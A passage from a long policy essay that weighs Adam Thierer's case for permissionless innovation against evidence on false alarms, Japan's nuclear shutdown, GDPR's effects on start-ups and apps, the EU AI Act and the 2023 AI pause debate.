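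Thierer also judges benefits by a more lenient standard than harms. He dismisses hypothetical harms but cites a forecast by the network equipment maker Cisco that 37 billion "intelligent things" would be online by 2020. His testimony to a Senate committee, *The Connected World* (Thierer 2015), added a forecast of 212 billion installed devices by the end of 2020. Definitions vary, but the research firm IoT Analytics counted fewer than 12 billion connected devices that year. A legislator who gives weight to such forecasts has no good reason to ignore harms merely because they are hypothetical.

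### What Thierer would use instead of new rules

Thierer told the senators that policy should be "responsive, not anticipatory". He wanted governments to rely on education, social norms, industry self-regulation and existing law, especially the common law, under which judges decide claims for injury or breach of contract case by case. The Federal Trade Commission would remain as a backstop against unfair or deceptive business practices.

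Social norms have sometimes worked as he expected. In the book he suggested that they might restrain wearable cameras such as Google Glass, a pair of glasses that could record video. Bars and cinemas banned the glasses, strangers objected to them, and Google stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015, without any legislature having to act. Norms worked here because people could see the camera, and they work less well against a company that collects data out of sight.

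Liability has a different weakness. In a 2016 checklist for policymakers, Thierer recommended relying on the common law, but also keeping and expanding the immunities that protect online intermediaries from lawsuits over what their users do. An injured person could still sue the user, who may be anonymous or have no money. Immunity may be good policy for other reasons, but a legislator cannot remove a company's liability and also count on it to make the company careful.

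Thierer's rule also assumes that a government can deal with a problem once it appears. The British scholar David Collingridge had questioned this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The law professor Nathan Cortez applied a similar point to regulators in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014). The FDA drafted a tentative policy on medical software in the 1980s, never completed it, and withdrew it in 2005, after software had spread throughout medicine. Cortez recommended that agencies worried about acting too early make firm rules with expiry dates instead of waiting.

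Collingridge's dilemma also gives Thierer some support, because a government that acts early does not yet know what effects a technology will have. The dilemma is a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse, whether they permit or restrict the technology.

### The rule reaches artificial intelligence

In August 2017, Thierer and two Mercatus co-authors, Andrea Castillo O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell, repeated the 2014 rule almost word for word in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* and applied it to AI. A month earlier, the entrepreneur Elon Musk had urged American governors to regulate AI before it did serious damage. The three authors recommended prudence and patience instead. Castro and McLaughlin (2019), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a similar case in *Ten ways the precautionary principle undermines progress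 in artificial intelligence*.

The Mercatus authors wanted to calm fears about jobs, inequality and physical injury. Waiting for harm before regulating is more reasonable for some of these than for others. If software displaces workers, the government can see it in employment figures and respond. Unequal treatment is harder to notice, because people whom a program rates as bad risks rarely learn how it rated others. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in the scores that Florida courts used to predict reoffending, but it first had to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people through a public records request. A company that sold such scores to private lenders or employers would have faced no such request. A policy of responding to harm therefore depends on rules, written in advance, that make harm visible.

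### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Thierer wrote that most technopanics "blow over in time", and he supported this with examples of fears that had faded. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, mostly describes justified alarms that governments did too little about. A British factory inspector reported on the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, for example, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none that they thought suitable. Thierer and the agency both chose cases by how they ended, so neither set can show how often alarms are false.

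Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) took a more systematic approach in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. Most came from a few works, including a book by Wildavsky, whose idea of resilience Thierer had adopted. Wildavsky's examples included acid rain and global warming.

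The researchers accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it passed two tests. A government must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. Four cases passed. In the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list their verdict on every case, and the totals are as follows:

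| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

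The critics had listed these 88 cases as examples of needless alarm, but nearly a third turned out to be real dangers. Anyone who cites a list of past panics should check each item on it.

But the researchers were counting mistaken regulations, while Thierer's claim is about mistaken fears. The alarm over the MMR vaccine was false and led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it is not among the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. It is in the same group as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women before its maker stopped selling it, so that group contains both false alarms and true ones.

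The researchers also set a higher bar for calling a risk false than for calling it real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated harm. He wrote that they had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, or weak statistical associations as proven causes. The Mercatus Center has similarly complained that policy choices can distort official risk assessments, which should be neutral. Hansen and Tickner concede that other analysts might classify the cases differently. If all 32 uncertain risks proved harmless, there could be as many as 36 false positives instead of four.

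Correctly judging a fear to be real does not show that a regulation was worth its cost. American government scientists found that acid rain had damaged some sensitive mountain forests but that most forests were not known to have suffered. That damage makes the risk real but does not establish how much a country should have spent on reducing it.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their evidence does not support this, because they took the false positives from critics of regulation and the missed warnings from a report about missed warnings. They also suggest that governments can quickly catch over-regulation. Yet saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, carried an American warning label from 1977 until 2000.

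### A false alarm that may have been worth heeding

The most instructive of the four genuine false positives was a flu scare in 1976, which did not involve a new technology. That January, a strain resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December because of reports linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

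Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the economy $7 billion. If a vaccine would prevent all of a loss that size, a $135 million programme would be worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic were above 2 percent. The officials' mistake was to neglect a cheaper and more reversible precaution. At a meeting in March, one member of the vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

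### Why the share of false alarms cannot settle policy

To make the same point more generally, suppose a government hears 100 alarms, of which 99 are false, and nobody can tell which one is true. Guarding against each alarm costs 1 unit, and neglecting the true one causes 1,000 units of damage.

Guarding against all 100 costs 100 units, while ignoring them all costs 1,000. Precaution is ten times cheaper, even though a sceptic who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 times out of 100. Changing the other assumptions can reverse the result:

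| Assumption | Cost of guarding against all 100 | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each precaution costs 20 units | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Precaution prevents only half the damage | 600 | 1,000 |
| A quick response limits the damage to 50 units | 100 | 50 |

In all four rows, 99 percent of the alarms are false, yet waiting costs less than precaution in only two of them. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss it would prevent. The record of past fears can at best provide the probability. In the original example, the probability is 0.01 and the loss is 1,000 units, so a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than 10 units per alarm.

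Thierer could accept this arithmetic but dispute the costs. If rules suppress valuable inventions, a precaution may cost far more than it appears to, as in the second row. The last row shows Wildavsky's case for resilience. Each of these claims is about particular technologies and rules, and needs its own evidence.

A long run of false alarms can also make people slow to recognise a true one. In late February 2020 Sunstein, whose criticisms of precaution Thierer often cites, wrote in a Bloomberg column that many people were more afraid of the new coronavirus than they had reason to be. Four weeks later Sunstein (2020) supported strong precautions in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*, although he found the costs and benefits unusually hard to estimate.

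### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Precautions can also kill people, and some of the best evidence comes from Japan. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied what happened after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Japan's other reactors stopped operating, utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive.

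Electricity prices rose most in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power, and the economists used this difference to separate the effect of prices from other changes in Japan. If expensive electricity was causing deaths, deaths in cold weather should have risen most where prices had risen most. They found that as prices rose, people used less electricity and more of them died during very cold weather. They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population.

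In a brief for the Cato Institute, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compare this with the accident's death toll. They cite a projection that radiation will eventually cause 130 deaths and an estimate that 1,232 people died as a result of the evacuation. The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the deaths in the 21 cities, so the comparison depends on extending the city estimate to the whole country. Scaling it up by population gives roughly 4,600 deaths, although this ignores regional differences in prices and climate. They conclude that ending nuclear production probably contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

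Thierer took up the finding at once. In *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 essay that the website HumanProgress reprinted, he wrote that the principle "can cost more lives than it saves". Introducing the essay in Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), he inaccurately described a government decision in 2011 to "entirely abandon nuclear energy". The reactors closed one after another for inspections and had to meet new safety standards before reopening. Nine had restarted by the time he wrote.

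The Japanese case is also awkward for permissionless innovation. Three reactors had melted down, so the harm was actual rather than hypothetical, and Thierer's rule would have allowed the government to act. The objection to the shutdown is that it did more harm than good, a judgment that requires comparing the two. The *Journal of Health Economics* published the study in 2021 under the title *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, which no longer mentioned the precautionary principle.

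Comparing the shutdown with the accident is also an imperfect test, because closing other reactors could only prevent future accidents. The evidence still supports Thierer's side. Counting only the deaths in the 21 cities, the shutdown would have saved lives overall only if the reactors would otherwise have caused an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every four years. Japan had had one in some 45 years of commercial nuclear power. Pollution from the extra fossil fuel would strengthen the case against the shutdown, while the possibility of a much worse accident near a large city would weaken it. The government might also have avoided many of the deaths by subsidising winter heating while the reactors were closed.

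Thierer's other example in the essay is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, a nutrient the body turns into vitamin A. He blames environmental activists and regulators for keeping it from malnourished children. Regulation did slow it down. But the researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover reported in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as much as ordinary rice, so not every death during the delay can be attributed to precaution.

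### Dickinson's defence of general law

In *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson defends Thierer's position, citing both Thierer and Cohen. He argues that societies first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then pass laws against it. Like Thierer, he would rely on general law, such as the rules on injury, contract, property and fraud, which judges can adapt case by case. He accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible but thinks it should be "rare, modest, and general".

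Some of the fears in his historical examples were well founded. The Catholic Church restricted printing because it feared the press would spread Protestant ideas, and the press did spread them. The Church's censorship was wrong for other reasons. Dickinson includes elevators among the technologies that frightened people into regulation, but he also writes that early freight lifts were notoriously unreliable, often with catastrophic results. People had good reason to fear them until engineers added safety devices.

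The comic book scare of the 1950s fits his account better. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed that comics caused delinquency, and the library scholar Carol Tilley later found that he had distorted his evidence. Congress did not legislate, but publishers adopted their own code to head off regulation, and Dickinson says the code stifled the art form for decades. The damage in this case came from industry self-regulation, which Thierer recommends as an alternative to law, though the publishers acted under threat of regulation.

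Dickinson's stronger arguments concern institutions and would hold even if every fear were justified. He argues that legislators cannot gather enough information about a fast-changing industry to write detailed rules for it, and that large companies have the means and motive to shape those rules in their own favour. Revising a regulation is also so slow and legally risky for agencies that outdated ones stay in force, a problem lawyers call ossification. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom he cites as an opponent, calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, although she too warns that badly timed rules can lock in early designs.

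Hansen and Tickner cite the same research on ossification and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They reason that agencies that struggle to issue rules at all will adopt few needless precautions and fail to adopt many justified ones. Both effects are plausible. An agency's slowness is a reason to hesitate before writing a detailed rule, but also a reason not to assume that the agency can act quickly once harm appears.

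Courts can respond to false alarms as well. Hansen and his colleagues included Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that many people suspected of causing birth defects, among their 88 cases and classed it as an alarm that no government had acted on. The manufacturer won nearly all the lawsuits, but it withdrew the drug in 1983 because of the cost of fighting them. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again. Ordinary injury law caused this gap, without any new statute or regulation.

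## 2018 to 2026: does precautionary regulation cost innovation?

Thierer's warning about precaution depends on evidence that cautious rules do economic damage. In recent years, he and his allies have used Europe as their main example. In *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" policy with America's "try-first" philosophy. He credited the American approach with making the country the world leader in nearly every part of computing and online commerce. He also wrote that the European approach had "devastated" the continent's digital economy, citing two *Wall Street Journal* articles for that claim. Economists have better evidence, but much of it concerns a single privacy law.

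### What American law did in the 1990s

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which the courts left in place, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 1997, the Clinton administration issued the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy statement that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business. Admirers argue that these policies allowed American internet companies to grow, while European caution prevented similar companies from emerging.

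The legal scholar Anupam Chander made a detailed case for this view in 2015. Bradford (2024) summarises his case in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* before disputing it. Chander credited Silicon Valley's success partly to limits on liability and weak privacy law. A website with millions of users cannot check every post, so it might never open if each post could lead to a lawsuit. Another scholar, Tal Zarsky, wrote that if Europe's 1995 privacy directive had applied everywhere, the world might not have had Facebook, Gmail or Amazon.

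Microsoft and Apple were founded in the 1970s and Amazon in 1994, so neither policy can explain why they began in America, though both may have helped them grow. Google and Facebook came later and rely on content that other people produce, so Section 230 probably mattered more to them. Europe has also given websites some protection from liability since 2000. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) describes the current European exemption as similar to Section 230 but more conditional.

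American policy also included some heavy regulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Thierer praises, overrode some state barriers to competition but also forced local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals. Bradford points to the government's break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984 and the rules that required carriers to treat internet traffic equally. Programmers could launch services without permission partly because the government restricted the companies that owned the networks.

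The European half of the claim also has a timing problem. The EU began enforcing its best-known privacy law in 2018, passed its main laws on large platforms in 2022 and adopted its AI Act in 2024. American companies had dominated the internet since well before 2018, so these laws cannot explain why Europe had produced so few rivals. Only older rules, such as the 1995 directive, could. Studies of the newer laws can still show whether rules of this kind discourage new companies.

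### Venture investment after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as informed consent, for using personal data, and gives people rights to see, correct and erase the data a company holds about them. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Companies must put safeguards in place before anyone has been hurt, so the law counts as anticipatory regulation in Thierer's scheme, though not as precaution in its strongest form.

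*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) tested whether investors put less money into young European technology companies after the GDPR took effect. It used difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change in European deals with the change in American deals over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that hits both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in technology shares. European and American deals had followed similar trends until about May 2018. By September, European companies were making 17.6 percent fewer deals than the American trend implied, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less.

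These figures measure the gap between Europe and America, which can be larger than Europe's loss. Suppose each has 100 deals and investors then move 10 of them from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals but now has 18 percent fewer than America. The three economists acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for this reason. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical model, and one alternative they report gives a 9 percent fall in deals.

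They later extended the data to cover January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, monthly deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. Results were similar when the economists compared Europe with the rest of the world, so investors moving money to America cannot explain the whole decline. Companies that relied heavily on data suffered more, as expected if the GDPR was the cause. The effect was largest in the first six months, and some of it lasted for the next six.

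*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use less. This controls for changes that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a general loss of confidence in the European economy. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups. Together, these studies are good evidence that the GDPR reduced investment in young companies, at least for a time.

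Advocates have sometimes overstated the result. In *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation reported a drop of more than 50 percent since the GDPR began. Combining the falls in the number and average size of deals gives about that figure, but it measures the change in Europe relative to America, not a drop in European investment since May 2018. When Jia and her co-authors directly estimated the percentage change in total money raised, they found a relative fall of 26.5 percent.

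### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported even larger effects on phone apps. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent.

The third of the apps that disappeared had together held only about 3.3 percent of the market, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps could matter much more, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. If half of all new apps never appear, some of the missing ones would have been popular. The researchers found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the total number of new apps did.

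They then used a model of consumer choice to estimate that the long-run benefit to app users would fall by 32 percent. This projection depends on how readily people would replace a missing app with a similar one, and it does not count any value of better privacy that users fail to notice. The evidence on privacy is modest. Before the GDPR, apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, accounted for 57 percent of the use of new apps. Afterwards they accounted for 47 percent, although apps had already been becoming less intrusive.

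The study's main weakness is that it has no untreated group for comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by European developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. Janßen and her co-authors conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, since it covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU. But the same pattern would appear if something else had removed the apps.

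In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns proposed that the number of apps fell because Google had been clearing old, copied and low-quality apps out of its store. The number fell by more than 116,000 on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. It is unlikely that so many developers independently withdrew their apps on the same day. Apple's store, which had always removed neglected apps, saw no comparable drop.

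Some of the evidence Janßen and her co-authors offer for blaming the GDPR fits both explanations. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions disappeared more often, and so did apps whose developers rarely updated them. A law that made personal data expensive to use could have this effect, but so could a clean-up of intrusive and neglected apps. Their survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

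By late 2018, the number of new apps entering Apple's store had also fallen by about half, which makes the decline in new apps harder to attribute to Google. But in 2017 Apple had begun to restrict apps built from commercial templates, which may explain part of its decline. The GDPR probably discouraged some developers, but the study cannot establish how many.

Some of the strongest evidence against privacy rules comes from the United States, where researchers can compare states with different laws. Jia and her co-authors cite work by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that state laws restricting the release of patient information made hospitals slower to adopt electronic medical records. They also found that a 10 percent increase in the use of these records could prevent 16 infant deaths per 100,000 births. This supports Thierer's view that a well-meant precaution can do serious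 harm that nobody notices at the time.

### French firms with just under 50 employees

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied a very different kind of rule: French labour requirements for firms with 50 or more employees. These firms must set up a works council, give it a budget and form a health and safety committee, among other obligations. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and less reason to invent something that would make it grow.

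The three economists found that firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate than their size would predict. These firms might differ from others in ways unrelated to regulation, so the economists also examined how firms responded when demand rose in their export markets. Most innovated more, but the response was much weaker among firms just below 50 employees. This is persuasive evidence that firms were holding back to avoid the rules.

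They combined these results with a model of economic growth and estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. They put the welfare loss at no less than 2.2 percent of consumption. Because the model treats the rules as a tax, this estimate excludes what employees gain from them.

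The magazine *Reason* reported these results as *Study Blames Regulation for Lower Rates of Innovation*, although its subheading specified labour regulation. A works council is not a precaution against a dangerous product, and the study did not test whether the benefits of safety rules outweigh their drawbacks. Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules discouraged only minor improvements, because a firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to aim for a breakthrough. Meyers and de Streel cite research suggesting that the GDPR had the opposite effect, shifting effort from radical innovation towards minor improvements. Since the two kinds of rule affected innovation in opposite ways, neither is a safe basis for predicting the effects of a law on AI.

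### Bradford's alternative explanation

European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, while American companies account for 73 percent. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that this gap is real but denies that technology regulation is the main cause. She points to four others:

- **A fragmented market.** A European start-up that wants to expand must deal with many national markets, whereas an American one starts with a large home market.
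- **Weak capital markets.** European companies depend more on bank loans and find it harder to raise the money they need to grow.
- **Harsh bankruptcy law.** Founders whose companies fail face heavier penalties, so fewer people take the risk.
- **Immigration policy.** Europe has done less than the United States to attract skilled people from abroad.

In a later summary of her argument, Bradford also cites Europe's less flexible labour markets. The French study supports her on this point with evidence that a European labour law discouraged companies from growing. This explanation differs from the one Thierer gave Congress.

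Her explanation also fits the timing better than one based on recent technology laws, since Europe had most of these problems before the internet companies emerged. But she does not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains. Regulation could still have contributed even if several other causes matter, and she accepts that the GDPR imposed real costs on small companies. Her statement that regulating the technology industry "is not where the problem lies" is therefore stronger than her evidence. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute made a more cautious claim than Thierer's when he called precaution "one of the reasons" for Europe's weakness, and the studies of venture investment are compatible with Withrow's claim.

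A libertarian could also reply that much of Bradford's list is government policy. Governments write bankruptcy codes, restrict immigration and make it costly to dismiss employees, so Europe may suffer from too much regulation even if its technology laws did little damage. That is a reasonable argument for changing those policies, but it gives a legislator little reason to reject an AI safety law.

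China is a third case. Jack Ma, who co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, credited the company's success partly to the lack of internet regulation in its early years. But the Chinese government also blocked some of the largest American competitors and controlled what people could publish. Comparing a few large economies cannot separate these influences, because the economies differ in too many ways.

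### When rules encourage innovation

The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more inventive. Economists have since divided his idea into three versions. The narrowest holds that regulation only changes what companies try to invent. The second holds that it causes some innovations that would not otherwise have happened, and the strongest holds that it makes companies more productive even after compliance costs. Meyers and de Streel judge that the first two have reasonable support, while the strongest remains controversial. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators, Amazon and Microsoft, and several of these members supported the project.

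One of their examples comes from the same years as Section 230. European authorities required mobile phone networks to use a single standard, GSM, while the United States allowed several standards to compete. Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped to develop GSM, became world leaders in network equipment. The common standard helped by giving manufacturers one large market, so restrictions on a dangerous product might not have the same effect. But the example is hard to reconcile with the idea that Europe falls behind whenever it regulates first.

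Carbon pricing is closer to a precaution. It makes pollution more expensive, and companies could respond by developing cleaner ways to produce energy. Meyers and de Streel report that many observers credit it with Europe's strength in green technology, but they warn that regulation works this way only if companies have a realistic alternative to develop. European lawmakers also hoped the GDPR would create a thriving privacy technology industry, but it has not.

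Bradford thinks the GDPR nevertheless turned innovation towards privacy, citing Apple as an example. In 2021, Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. The change cost Meta billions of dollars a year in advertising, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose. The example shows that a company can profit from protecting privacy, but it is weak evidence for the benefits of regulation, because Bradford herself says Apple was pursuing a business strategy and not only responding to European law.

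### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. EPICENTER, a network of European free-market think tanks, argued in *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) that the GDPR and the AI Act impose costs that only large companies can afford. It expected the AI Act to be even more complex than the GDPR.

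Most estimates of the cost of the EU's AI Act are forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, predicted that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over the next five years. Researchers whose cost estimates the center had used objected that it had applied the cost of compliance for high-risk systems to AI spending in general. The prediction also got the timing wrong, because the high-risk requirements were not due to apply until August 2026, after the five years had ended.

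In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone those requirements, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This supports Dickinson's point that legislators know little when they write detailed rules. It also shows that a government can reconsider a precaution before the precaution does much damage. The proposal was a political judgment that the rules were too burdensome, and it does not measure the burden.

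Meyers and de Streel, writing in September 2026, note that critics often say the act puts disproportionate barriers in the way of European AI companies, and that this criticism is not always unreasonable. To test it, an economist would need to compare companies that the act covers with similar ones that it does not, as Jin and her co-authors did for the GDPR. This will be difficult if the act, like the GDPR, changes how companies behave outside Europe.

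The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with extra duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties, while Meta refused. The signatures suggest that three of the largest developers found the duties tolerable, but do not show what compliance cost them or whether it delayed any products.

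### Rules that cover only the largest developers

The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, and much of the damage that economists have found fell on young companies. Complying with a law usually involves some costs, such as legal advice, that do not depend on a company's size. Bradford cites an estimate that the 500 largest American companies spent an average of $16 million each preparing for the GDPR. A company that spends billions on data centres can easily afford that, but a start-up could not. A law that covers only the developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, would spare start-ups the direct cost. The GDPR studies are therefore poor evidence that such a law would reduce the number of new companies.

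Regulation may also burden small companies indirectly, through the larger companies they depend on. Before the GDPR took effect, Google, Facebook and Apple tightened their own rules for the smaller companies that relied on their services. Jia and her co-authors think this may have raised those companies' costs. Many start-ups now build their products on frontier models, whose developers could similarly pass on the cost of a safety law through higher prices or stricter terms.

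The French study is relevant because a law that exempts smaller developers gives those just below the threshold a reason to stay there. However, France has many firms with nearly 50 employees, while few companies are close to building a frontier model, and those that are have a great deal to gain by growing. A developer is unlikely to give up a large share of the AI market to avoid publishing a safety plan, but it might if crossing the threshold meant waiting a year for a licence. Aghion and his co-authors also found that most of the loss came from reduced innovation by firms above the threshold, so exempting small companies does not prevent all of it.

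Europe's platform laws are a closer parallel than the GDPR. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *Continent of Contradictions* explains, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act place most of their obligations on the largest services. Bradford expects that measuring the Digital Markets Act's effect on innovation will take years. A study that Amazon commissioned predicted that the act would reduce innovation overall, partly because a growing company would know that success would bring more regulation.

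Some evidence suggests that regulation has already delayed AI products. In 2024, Apple withheld AI features from European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act. It released them there in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. The delay affected millions of people, even though the law applied to only a few companies. A safety rule that delayed a frontier model would likewise affect every business that used the model, so the harm would depend more on the length of the delay than on the number of developers covered.

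## 2022 to 2024: the argument is turned on existential risk from AI

Thierer called the fear of AI a technopanic as early as 2017, in an essay titled *The Growing AI Technopanic*, when few American legislators were considering rules for AI. Interest grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2023, Thierer had left the Mercatus Center and was writing for the R Street Institute. His running list of his work on AI has more than forty entries for 2023.

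Thierer's earlier cases had mostly concerned harms that a society can survive, such as data breaches. Some critics of AI were now warning of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a risk is difficult for anyone who relies on resilience, because a society cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Thierer had already conceded part of this point in a 2020 blog post, *Existential Risk & Emerging Technology Governance*, where he wrote that there may be "very legitimate existential threats" and that these would still need binding law. He added that far too many people used the term for lesser risks.

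### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It posed four questions, about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. Tens of thousands of people signed it.

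The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", a line that Richards (2023) quoted in a reply for the US Chamber of Commerce. Like the strong precautionary principle, this condition puts the burden of proof on developers, but only for the most powerful systems.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The statement did not propose any law.

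Thierer, Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole answered the pause letter in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They called for a pause in "dystopian AI thinking". They argued that people have repeatedly overcome grave threats, and that a country that stopped would be exposed to rivals that did not. Their example was the Soviet Union, which secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty. In *On Pausing AI* (2023), Thierer also recommended a discussion between Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two leading AI scientists. Ng and LeCun accepted rules for particular uses of AI but thought it a serious mistake to stop developing the underlying technology. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so the field's most eminent researchers disagreed.

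*The permanent pause?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that the letter ignored how governments behave, and cited a Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. This is a better argument than the charge of panic because it would apply even if the danger were real. No major laboratory paused, so nobody found out whether a six-month pause would have been extended.

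### Thierer's papers for R Street

Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, applied the rule from *Permissionless Innovation* to AI and warned against locking developers in an "innovation cage". He announced the paper in *What Policy Vision for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as the first of three on how to make AI safe without heavy regulation. In his best example, federal policy on broadcasting licences in the 1950s kept a company called DuMont from building a national television network, and viewers waited about thirty years for a fourth one. Licensing can protect established companies, which is a good reason to be wary of licensing AI developers. But the regulators wanted to encourage local programming, so we can learn little from the case about rules meant to prevent accidents.

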